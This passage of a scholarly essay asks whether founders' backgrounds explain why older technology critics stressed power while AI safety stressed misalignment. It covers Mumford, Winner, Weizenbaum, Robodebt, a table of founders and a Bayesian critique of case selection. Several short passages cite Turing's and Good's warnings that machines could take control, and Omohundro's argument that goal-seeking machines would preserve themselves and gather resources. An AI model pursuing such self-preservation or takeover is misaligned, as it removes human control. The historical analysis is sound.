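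Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that even in a dictatorship "the center now lies in the system itself". He thought that the managers and scientists who ran the system had become its prisoners too. He said most people accept the system in return for a "magnificent bribe" of material goods, given on the condition that they ask for nothing the system does not provide. Herbert Marcuse made much the same point that year about the comforts of industrial society.

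Mumford soon returned to the role of rulers. In the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1970), he wrote that the Sun God, "the symbol of centralized power", had become the model for all human institutions, and he compared the computer to that god's all-seeing eye. Such an eye would be very useful to a government. Mumford also underestimated the people he described as parts of a machine. In the twelfth century BC, the workmen who built the pharaohs' tombs stopped work because their grain rations were late, and officials had to supply them with grain.

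### What Winner meant by "out of control"

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political scientist Langdon Winner distinguished several processes that people confuse when they say technology is out of control, and none of them requires a machine with a will.

The car can illustrate Winner's ideas. Millions of people bought cars for their own reasons, and together they produced suburbs and traffic jams that nobody had planned, which Winner called drift. He added that although nobody intends such side effects, the original plans seldom include anything to prevent them. In his version of the technological imperative, a society that wants cars has to reorganize itself to supply the roads, fuel, refineries and traffic police they need. People may also change their goals to suit the equipment they have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, a highway department with a large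 staff and many bulldozers will tend to conclude that the country needs more highways.

Winner also argued that in a large, complex technical system, each person understands only a small part and can truthfully say that the harm came from somewhere else. Citizens who want to hold someone responsible then cannot find anyone who made the decision.

Winner's account of reverse adaptation is less impersonal than it sounds. He described large organizations that control their markets, influence the agencies meant to regulate them, and look for missions that fit their technology. People have to lobby the regulators and propose the new missions, so in these passages Winner was describing managers who use power, though perhaps without thinking much about what it is for.

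Winner didn't believe that technology determines history. He preferred the term "somnambulism" to determinism, according to a selection of quotations in STS Infrastructures' *Autonomous Technology Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*. Since sleepwalkers can wake up, he proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which people would disconnect a system for a while to learn what had come to depend on it, and then decide whether they wanted it back.

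Three years later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner put much more weight on deliberate power. He rejected as naive the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and then molds society. One of his examples was a Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. Its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, installed molding machines that produced worse castings at a higher cost. He used them to get rid of the skilled men who had organized a union, and abandoned the machines after three years.

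### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) called the programmer the sole lawgiver of a universe and wrote that no emperor had ever had such obedient subjects. In a later chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", he described programmers who no longer understand what they rule and explained how they lose that authority.

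A large program grows over many years. Programmers fix a fault by adding a patch, then leave for other jobs, and their successors add patches to the patches. Weizenbaum quoted the observation of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, that the programmer of such a system no longer knows what it will do and instead hopes it will work. Weizenbaum thought this had serious results: institutions make decisions by rules that nobody can state any longer, and nobody dares to change those rules because a change might break something else, so people can only add to the program.

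A program can also be incomprehensible in a weaker sense. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews teaching notes on Weizenbaum, points out that someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. The reason hardly matters in chess, where everyone can see who won, but someone refused a loan by a program needs to know why.

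Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg, in the MIT thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, argued that the less people can understand a computer system, the more they have to trust it. Officials can exploit this trust. Weizenbaum's example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia, when Pentagon computers converted true reports of the raids into false ones that placed them in South Vietnam. Officials who read the printouts believed them. When the deception came out, the country's highest-ranking officer complained that the military had become slaves to its computers, although the people who had arranged the false reports understood the program well.

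### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt, the Australian program that averaged welfare recipients' earnings evenly over a year, looks at first like a machine that had escaped its owners' control. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost their job appeared to earn A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefits.

The size of the false debt depended on the benefit rules. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person with no income should receive the full A$500. With the imaginary income of A$1,000, the entitlement shrinks to

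A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 altogether. A 10 percent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. Averaging also understates income for the 13 fortnights of work, but the person received no benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings all year. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford calls it "completely flawed" because many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, and experts had long known this.

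### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a public inquiry into the scheme. Her *Report* (2023) found that data matching itself was not new. Staff had previously picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, looked for an explanation and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notifications a week, and recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

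In 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department after it wrote to them, so its officials could expect averaging to decide most cases by default. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The letters' designers deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that recipients would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

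Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. In 2017, officials gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. When members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, the department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

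Her inquiry referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department as it prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development and later became prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the result also cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

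### Refunds and compensation

Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach gave the most recent totals in June 2026, when he approved a new class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. According to Beach (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. From 2020 it refunded what it had collected and canceled the rest.

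The settlement totals A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier one. Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The court awarded A$35 million of the compensation to the company that helped finance the case, which has since appealed over its payout, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so the average payment is at most about A$3,500.

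Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took money from them, or A$1,000 if it did not but the demand still caused them a loss. Those who want more have to document their losses. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The canceled and refunded debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so most of the "cost" is money the government had no right to claim.

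### Who could have stopped it

Robodebt's software had no goals of its own and only divided, subtracted and sent letters. It failed at its official purpose of recovering real overpayments, much as Wiener's bottle factory failed its owner by following instructions. Someone who sincerely believed in 2015 that averaging would find real debts could call the result misalignment. That excuse was not available to anyone who had read and understood the legal advice, and by early 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false debts.

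There is better evidence that nobody was in control of Robodebt. Two departments shared the work, the Ombudsman relied on what they told him, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption agency attributed Morrison's failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The scheme also fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation. Data matching had found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, so officials assumed there must be about as many debts to collect.

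In November 2019 an Australian minister announced that the government would no longer raise Robodebt debts from averaged income alone, and the practice ended. The software did not prevent the change, and no competitor forced Australia to continue. Someone with authority could have given the same order years earlier, but some of the people who knew why it was needed had concealed the reasons. Robodebt therefore mostly supports the view that the danger of computers is a question of power, though nobody had to plan it as oppression. Officials wanted to deliver savings and then to defend what they had already said, and the people they harmed were among those least able to fight back.

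The program was also not incomprehensible in Weizenbaum's sense, since a schoolchild could check the division by 26. Recipients couldn't understand their debts because the government did not tell them how it had calculated the amounts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules for outside experts to examine. These measures would help against this kind of secrecy, but much less against a program that its own programmers no longer understand.

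### Sorting the critics again

Australia's Robodebt scheme began partly as a blunder and became a cover-up, while its method of calculating debts stayed the same. A critic's examples are therefore a poor guide to which danger the critic feared. The critic's view of who could stop the machine is a better guide.

Ellul thought that practically nobody could control technology, so his view fits neither the concern about power nor the concern about misalignment. Mumford blamed a king for the ancient megamachine and the system itself for the modern one. Marcuse in 1964 and Winner in parts of his 1977 book were close to Ellul, though by 1980 Winner had moved toward treating the danger as a question of power. Weizenbaum feared both programs that nobody understood and officials who used them to avoid responsibility. Wiener, who compared machines to a djinnee and described corporations as working like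 machines, warned at different times about power, misalignment and systems that nobody controls.

The Irvine researchers, the labor scholars and most of the surveillance scholars treated computers mainly as instruments. This is only partly true of cybernetics, critical theory and Weizenbaum. Many of the older critics feared a loss of control, but of these writers only Wiener wrote much about machines that might pursue their own goals. An argument about founders has to explain this narrower difference from AI safety. It also has to account for Ellul, Mumford and Winner, who are missing from a list of traditions known for writing about power.

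## Who founded the traditions and how they differed from AI safety's founders

The argument about founders holds only if different kinds of people founded AI safety and the older traditions. Whether they did depends on which part of their background one compares. Demographic origin (sex, ethnicity, class and country) mostly stays the same, while training, politics, and employer or patron can change several times. Joseph Weizenbaum and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, both came from Jewish families, but Weizenbaum had mathematics degrees and a professorship at MIT, while Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college.

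### The founders side by side

The table lists fifteen founders of the older traditions, starting with cybernetics, followed by critical theory, the 1970s critics, labor scholarship and surveillance studies. The last two rows cover Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the two people Burden et al. focus on in their history of AI safety in the 2000s. A transhumanist wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

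| Founder | Origin | Training | Politics | Employer or patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | American; son of a Jewish professor | Mathematics, logic | Against both Marxism and free-market ideology | MIT; wartime research committee |
| Max Horkheimer | German; son of a Jewish manufacturer | Philosophy | Marxist | Weil family |
| Friedrich Pollock | German; son of a Jewish businessman | Economics | Communist | Weil family |
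| Herbert Marcuse | German; son of a Jewish factory owner | Philosophy | Social Democrat, then Marxist | Weil family; US intelligence; universities |
| Joseph Weizenbaum | German; Jewish refugee | Mathematics | Opponent of the Vietnam War | General Electric; MIT |
| Rob Kling | American | Engineering, AI | Public say over government computing | University of California; National Science Foundation |
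| Kenneth Kraemer | American | Public administration | Public say over government computing | University of California; National Science Foundation |
| Harry Braverman | American; working-class Jewish family | Coppersmith | Trotskyist, then independent Marxist | Shipyard, steel industry, publishing |
| David Noble | American; Jewish background | Chemistry, history | Marxist | MIT |
| Mike Cooley | Irish | Engineering | Socialist; union president | Lucas Aerospace |
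| Kristen Nygaard | Norwegian | Mathematics | Liberal, then Labor | Defense research; state research council |
| James Rule | American | Sociology | Democratic left | State University of New York |
| Oscar Gandy | Black American | Sociology, communication | Critic of racial inequality | University of Pennsylvania |
| Roger Clarke | Australian | Commerce, information systems | Privacy campaigner | Australian National University; own consultancy |
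| Shoshana Zuboff | American; the only woman | Philosophy, social psychology | Legal limits on data companies | Harvard Business School |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | American; Orthodox Jewish family | Self-taught | Libertarian, transhumanist | Own institute; private donors |
| Nick Bostrom | Swedish | Philosophy, physics, neuroscience | Transhumanist | Oxford; private donor |

### Sex, ethnicity and class

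Fourteen of the fifteen founders of the older traditions are men, and all fifteen came from North America, Western Europe or Australia. Gandy is the only Black founder in the table. Zuboff, the only woman, was among the first women to receive tenure at Harvard Business School. This group of mostly white men wrote a lot about power, and anyone who attributes AI safety's priorities to its founders being white men has to explain why.

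When the founders of the older traditions did the work that made them known, all but Braverman held academic or technical posts, several of them at MIT or Harvard. Braverman ran a small socialist publishing house. Yudkowsky, who had no degree and started his own institute at about twenty, was by this measure more of an outsider than nearly all of them. Some of the professors did meet resistance. Wiener, for example, blamed anti-Semitism for his failure to get a permanent post at Harvard, although his father was, according to The New York Review of Books, the first Jew to become a professor there.

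At least seven of the fifteen came from Jewish families. According to Jacobs's *The Frankfurt School, Jewish Lives, and Antisemitism*, the overwhelming majority of those formally associated with the Frankfurt institute before it went into exile were men of wholly or partly Jewish origin. Several of them denied that experience of prejudice had made them suspicious of power. Pollock, quoted in Jay's *The Dialectical Imagination* (1973), wrote that until the last years before Hitler they "had no feeling of insecurity originating from our ethnic descent". Félix Weil, who conceived the institute and paid for much of it, heatedly rejected any suggestion that being Jewish had influenced its members' ideas.

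Jay thinks their denials were so insistent that they suggest being Jewish did influence them. They had grown up before the First World War, when even assimilated Jews must have felt somewhat apart from other Germans, and he suspects that this left a bitterness which fed their criticism of society, though he calls it only one contributing factor. He may well be right, but a historian who treats denial as a sign of influence has no way to discover that there was none. Yudkowsky's Orthodox Jewish upbringing did not lead him to the same subject.

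Four of the fifteen fled the Nazis. The police closed the Frankfurt institute in March 1933 for "tendencies hostile to the state", and Horkheimer fled to Switzerland that month. Weizenbaum's family left Germany in 1936. Neither founder of AI safety went through anything comparable. But Horkheimer and Pollock had supported Weil's plan for a Marxist institute more than ten years before Hitler took power, so exile cannot be the origin of their politics. It probably does more to explain the darker tone of their writing in the 1940s.

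Class separates the founders of labor scholarship from those of critical theory at least as clearly as it separates either group from AI safety's founders. The critical theorists Horkheimer, Pollock and Marcuse, who wrote about domination, were sons of business owners. Lenhard (2024), in *Friedrich Pollock. The Éminence Grise of the Frankfurt School*, describes Pollock as an industrialist's son who wanted to abolish private property. Jay notes that none of them adopted a working-class way of life, despite their solidarity with the proletariat. The labor scholars Braverman and Cooley both began as apprentices in metal trades.

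### Training

Burden et al. describe the AI safety of the 2000s as a turn from speculation to the tools of decision theory and Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. Researchers using these tools treat an AI system as an agent that maximizes expected value. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. Someone who thinks about machines this way has to begin by asking what the machine values, and asks who owns it later, if at all.

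Among the founders of the earlier traditions, only Wiener wrote much about machines with goals of their own, and his training was also the most similar to that of AI safety's founders. He earned a doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen, and his gun predictor minimized an average error, which is mathematically similar to maximizing an expected value.

Kling is an exception to this pattern. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on artificial intelligence while working in the AI laboratory of the Stanford Research Institute, and his program used the proof of one theorem as a guide to proving a similar one. Of the fifteen, he had the training closest to AI research. Within a few years he was studying which officials gained from a city's computers. Weizenbaum and Nygaard had studied mathematics, and Cooley was an engineer, so a third of the older founders had technical training.

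Eight of the others came from the humanities and social sciences, but so did Bostrom, at least in part. He took his doctorate in philosophy, as Horkheimer and Marcuse did. Horkheimer wrote his thesis on Kant, while Bostrom wrote his on how to reason about probability when the evidence depends on somebody being there to observe it. Narrower labels, such as "German social philosophy" and "decision theory", would separate the two men, but then almost every founder in the table would have his own label, and we couldn't compare groups.

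### Politics

At least eight of the older founders belonged to the socialist or labor left. Marcuse joined the German Social Democrats in 1917 and sat on a soldiers' council in Berlin during the revolution, according to Frankfurt University Library's *Herbert Marcuse*. He left the party in 1919 because he thought it had betrayed the workers. Half a century later people called him the guru of the New Left, a title he rejected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*. Braverman belonged to the Trotskyist Socialist Workers Party until 1953. Nygaard had been active in Norway's Liberal Party and moved to Labor around the time he began working with the metalworkers' union. Rule has long helped edit *Dissent*, a magazine of the democratic left.

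Wiener's politics are harder to classify. As a young journalist he reported on the bad conditions of mill workers in Lawrence, Massachusetts, and Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* counts him as part of the left. The New York Review of Books says he found Marxism as destructive of human values as free-market capitalism. His 1949 letter to the union leader Walter Reuther fits neither description fully. Wiener told Reuther that he had tried and failed before to interest the unions in automatic machinery. If Reuther turned him down too, he would probably look for a company with an honest and liberal labor policy, though he admitted he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the results. A committed socialist would hardly have considered a company. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) contain correspondence between the two men up to 1952.

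Neither founder of AI safety came from this left. Yudkowsky has called himself a libertarian, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The two groups therefore differ more clearly in politics than in sex, ethnicity or broad type of training.

The difference is less informative than it looks, because Marxists by definition ask who owns the machinery, so it is nearly a tautology that the labor scholarship they founded studied power. Libertarian politics doesn't explain AI safety's opposite emphasis very well either, since libertarians have always worried about the power of the state and might easily have started with Dominique Dubarle's governing machine. Transhumanism is a more likely connection to AI safety's subject, because people who hope to exceed human intelligence have a reason to think about what a greater intelligence would do. Kling, Kraemer and Clarke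 are exceptions among the scholars of power, since they put power at the center of their work without belonging to any socialist movement that figures in it.

### Employers and personal experience

Several founders of the earlier traditions had worked for the organizations they later criticized. Wiener designed a gun predictor for the American military. Weizenbaum built a check-processing system for a bank, and the Pentagon funded the MIT computer project on which he wrote ELIZA. Nygaard spent twelve years in Norwegian defense research before he began helping unions. Marcuse worked for American intelligence during the war and for the State Department afterward. Cooley designed parts for a company that got some of its income from military contracts.

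Some of them said such work changed their minds. In the letter the *Atlantic Monthly* published in 1947, Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act". According to the *New York Review of Books*, the bombs confirmed a belief he had been forming for years, and he then broke with both government and industry. He still accepted patronage from the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for his later work with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

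Weizenbaum's turning point had more to do with users and their illusions than with any employer. According to *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he was startled by how readily people believed that ELIZA understood them, and he became a critic only after much soul-searching.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no such history. Bostrom worked in universities and Yudkowsky at his own institute. In essays he published in 2008, Yudkowsky traced his concern to an argument. As a teenager he had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do what was right without anyone arranging it. He later decided that this was a mistake, though his origin and schooling were the same as before. Burden et al. report that his institute's original mission was to build safe advanced AI, and that nobody can say exactly when it turned to the safety problem.

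This contrast in experience is one of the clearer ones in the table, but it partly reflects the different periods. The early critics could hardly have used a computer without working for a large organization, whereas by 2000 individuals could own one. At that time, no organization had an advanced AI system for Yudkowsky to work on and later regret.

### The money behind the institutes

Critical theory and AI safety both depended on rich private donors. Hermann Weil, Félix's father, who had made a fortune exporting grain from Argentina, promised the Frankfurt institute 120,000 marks a year. Jay reports that an unmarried assistant needed about 200 marks a month, so the gift would have supported about 50 of them. Fleck (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Frankfurt School*, estimates that it was worth about half a million of today's dollars a year. In the mid-1930s Félix and his sister each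 gave a further sum worth roughly $16 million today.

Bertolt Brecht joked about a rich man who, troubled by the world's poverty, left money for an institute to find its source, which was himself. Félix Weil, the patron of the Frankfurt institute, did not steer its scholars away from his own business, though the joke suggests a patron should want to. This was largely because Weil was a Marxist. He and his friends first thought of calling it the Institute for Marxism, and dropped the name only because it was too provocative. A historian who had considered becoming its director remembered Weil demanding total control over its intellectual life. But Jay doubts that Weil ever had much influence over the ideas, and the next director quickly established his own authority.

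In exile Pollock managed the money, and by Fleck's account he lost about a million dollars in 1937 alone. Fleck holds that Horkheimer and Pollock stripped Weil of his fortune, and he considers whether Horkheimer was a confidence man. Fleck is hostile to both men and gives the wrong year of death for each. But other historians agree that the losses were serious. Weil gave away most of what he had and died poor.

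The Singularity Institute began with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford depended at first on a gift from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing. Like Weil, these donors supported people whose views they largely shared. The two groups also had similar reasons for setting up separate institutes. Weil's friends wanted to work across disciplines on subjects that German universities neglected, and in 2000 hardly any university would have hired someone to study superintelligent machines. Private money let both groups choose topics that established departments would have refused, so it cannot by itself explain why they chose different ones.

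The other traditions had more ordinary funding. Governments paid for a good deal of research into how governments use computers to gain power. The US government's National Science Foundation paid for the Irvine group's study of 42 cities, and Norway's state research council supported Nygaard's project with the metalworkers. Most of the surveillance scholars lived on university salaries.

### Who a list of founders leaves out

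A list like this one favors people who wrote famous books. Hilda Weiss joined the Frankfurt institute in 1924 as one of its first doctoral students. She was a trade unionist who had worked in the Zeiss optical factory, and her thesis compared it with Ford's plant in Detroit. Horkheimer had also worked in a factory, but his father owned it. Counting Weiss as a founder would put a woman with experience of the shop floor among critical theory's originators.

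The sociologist Sally Hacker shared an office with Noble at MIT in 1975. The obituary *David F. Noble* records that he first considered the place of gender in science and technology at her "insistent urging". The Lucas shop stewards and the Norwegian metalworkers did much of the thinking that made Cooley and Nygaard known. Counting them as founders would make labor scholarship look far less academic. Sabine Atkins, who helped start AI safety's first institute, is similarly missing from most accounts of that field.

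Frankfurt University Library lists Marcuse as a co-founder of the institute in 1930, but Jay says he joined at the end of 1932, nearly ten years after it opened. Weil, Pollock and Carl Grünberg started it. Grünberg, its first director, was a historian of the labor movement who took little interest in theory. If he is treated as the founder, the tradition began with archives and trade union history, and someone else added the idea of instrumental reason later.

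The picture of AI safety's founders changes even more, because the table lists only two. Burden et al. trace several of the field's ideas to earlier people. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, warned in 1993 that it might end in the "physical extinction of the human race". Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Good was a mathematician, the son of Jewish immigrants to Britain, and a codebreaker during the Second World War. He closely resembled Wiener in origin, training and wartime employer.

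Wiener could be placed in either group. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* presents him as the predecessor of Yudkowsky and of Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has warned about AI. Moving him to the AI safety group would divide the two groups more neatly by subject but make their backgrounds more alike, since he was an MIT professor who had worked for the military, broken with it, and offered his help to a trade union.

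## Whether the comparison shows that founders decide a field's emphasis

Counting Norbert Wiener as a forerunner of AI safety instead of a founder of cybernetics visibly changes the comparison, because each side has so few people. Such a small comparison has to support a large conclusion about a history that never happened. The argument has five premises:

1. The founders of the older traditions had different backgrounds from the founders of AI safety.
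2. The older traditions put power first, while AI safety put misalignment first.
3. Both groups were thinking about comparable machines in comparable times.
4. Whoever picked the older traditions for the comparison did so without regard to what they emphasized.
5. The older traditions reached their views independently of one another.

If all five premises were true, the founders' backgrounds would explain the difference well, and other founders would probably have given AI safety another emphasis. Premise 1 is true of politics and of experience inside large organizations, but much less true of sex or ethnicity. Premise 2 is true in a narrow form, since Wiener was the only older critic who wrote much about machines with goals of their own. The other three premises are weaker.

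### Mill's two methods

The argument combines two methods that the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, an investigator collects cases with the same result and looks for the only circumstance they share. If several guests fall ill after a dinner, and oysters are the only dish they all ate, the oysters are the likely cause. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case that has the result with one that doesn't, where the two are alike in every respect but one. If two guests ate the same meal except that only one had oysters, and only that guest fell ill, the oysters are again the likely cause.

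The method of agreement fails here because the older traditions shared more than having founders unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. For example, they mostly wrote about machines and institutions that already existed, while AI safety's founders wrote about machines that nobody had built. Someone studying an existing computer can find out who owns it and how they use it, but a superintelligent machine has no owner yet, so it is natural to begin with what the machine might do. That could explain the difference in emphasis, whoever the founders were.

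The method of difference fails here because the traditions differ in more than their founders' politics. AI safety and critical theory, for instance, also differ in country, decade, discipline and available machines. Mill similarly thought nobody could use the method to learn whether tariffs make a country rich, because no two countries are alike in everything except their tariffs.

### What a counterfactual claim requires

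The conclusion is also a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The effect of replacing Yudkowsky depends on who replaces him. Another self-taught transhumanist would probably have changed little. Rob Kling, who moved from AI research to studying city governments, would have changed the institute's politics and its methods at the same time, so nobody could tell which change mattered. The donors might also have refused to pay for Kling's project.

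Yudkowsky may have caused AI safety's emphasis even if the field would have had the same emphasis without him. Burden et al. trace the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good to Vernor Vinge, who drew heavily on Good and wrote years before Yudkowsky founded anything. If Yudkowsky had become a lawyer, another of Vinge's readers might have started a similar institute.

Whether founders decide a field's emphasis also depends on how the field is defined. If "AI safety" means the study of misalignment, no founders could have given it a different emphasis, because people who studied power would have founded some other field. The claim makes sense only if the term covers all serious harm from advanced AI.

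### Choosing cases for the answer they give

Premise 4 is false. The five traditions are on the list because they are known for writing about power, and simple arithmetic shows how much this weakens the argument.

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes's rule it multiplies the odds that the claim is true. Imagine that if founders matter, a tradition with founders unlike AI safety's has an 80 percent chance of putting power first, and that if they don't matter, the chance is 50 percent. A researcher draws five such traditions at random and finds that all five put power first. The likelihood ratio is

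(0.8 / 0.5)⁵ = 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

Someone who started with even odds should now think the claim about 91 percent likely.

But if the researcher admits only traditions that put power first, all five are certain to do so, whether founders matter or not. The likelihood ratio is

1 / 1 = 1

and the odds do not move. Fifty traditions chosen this way would be no better than five.

A random sample would also include traditions that did not put power first. Each such tradition multiplies the ratio by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so a few are enough to reverse the result.

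| Traditions that put power first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5, drawn at random | 10.5 |
| 5 of 6, drawn at random | 4.2 |
| 5 of 8, drawn at random | 0.67 |
| 5 of 10, drawn at random | 0.11 |
| 5 of 5, chosen for putting power first | 1 |

Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner all wrote books arguing, at least in part, that nobody controls technology. Adding these three cases would make the score five of eight, which is weak evidence against the claim. That number deserves little weight, because the percentages are invented and the three cases were not chosen at random. The last row, however, is 1 whatever the starting percentages.

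### Who borrowed from whom

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent, since neighboring peoples copy one another's customs. Researchers still call this Galton's problem, and it undermines premise 5.

Dominique Dubarle described the governing machine in a review of Wiener's book, so the two men's views are hardly independent. Joseph Weizenbaum took the term "instrumental reason" from Max Horkheimer. Philip Agre built on the Irvine group's work on city governments and then became an important author in surveillance studies. Shoshana Zuboff wrote first about paper mills and later about surveillance. Critical theory and labor scholarship both began from Karl Marx, who had asked who owns the machinery long before electronic computers existed.

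Other links are looser. In his introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Steve Heims named Weizenbaum and David Noble among those who "carry on where Wiener left off". His remark is good evidence that an informed reader saw a resemblance, but not that either man got his ideas from Wiener.

If borrowing reduced the five traditions to the equivalent of two independent ones, even a random sample would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6² = 2.56. But people also choose what to borrow, and Weizenbaum's background may have influenced his choice to read Horkheimer instead of Good.

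AI safety has the same problem, because its ideas come largely from a few people who knew or read one another. The two sides also share a source in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear that machines might one day rule them. Wiener played down the book's warning in 1950, and Alan Turing cited it a year later when he gave a warning of his own.

### Turing and Good

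Turing and Good were thinking about computers when only governments and a few large institutions had any. Both had broken German codes for the British state at Bletchley Park, so they knew well what a government could do with such machines. If early computers naturally made people think about the organizations that owned them, Turing and Good should have thought about those organizations too.

In a 1951 lecture, Turing instead said that once machines could think, it would not take long for them "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early warnings. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from that year. Turing thought that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but that we should still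 feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing had given some thought to power. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he predicted that computers would take over the work of the experts who programmed them. He suspected that those experts might protect their jobs by surrounding the work with mystery and talking well-chosen gibberish. This resembles the struggle over who holds the knowledge that Harry Braverman wrote about, though Turing did not clearly side with the workers.

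In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to AI safety's main concern. Good's better-known paper went through its final drafts four years later and appeared two years after that. The filmmaker James Barrat interviewed Good's friends for a book, and an excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects the idea with Good's interest in neural networks. Barrat says that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns. Good had already described the idea in his 1959 report.

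Good and Turing both had personal reasons to fear governments, yet their writing about computers mostly concerned the machines. Good's father had escaped the pogroms in Poland. Britain punished sex between men, and a court convicted Turing, who was gay, of gross indecency in 1952.

Good's later change of mind is equally hard to explain by his background. His 1965 paper began with the statement that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His origin and training were the same as in 1965. His new reason was international competition, which he thought would keep rival countries from stopping and make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

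Turing and Good are also a selected sample. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute Yudkowsky had founded, was looking for people who had anticipated its concerns, much as historians of surveillance look for people who anticipated theirs. The two cases show that some people who thought about early computers did not put power first, but not how common such people were.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

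An organization that changed its subject can be more informative than one that never did. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, for people worried about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020) use archives and interviews to tell its history in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*.

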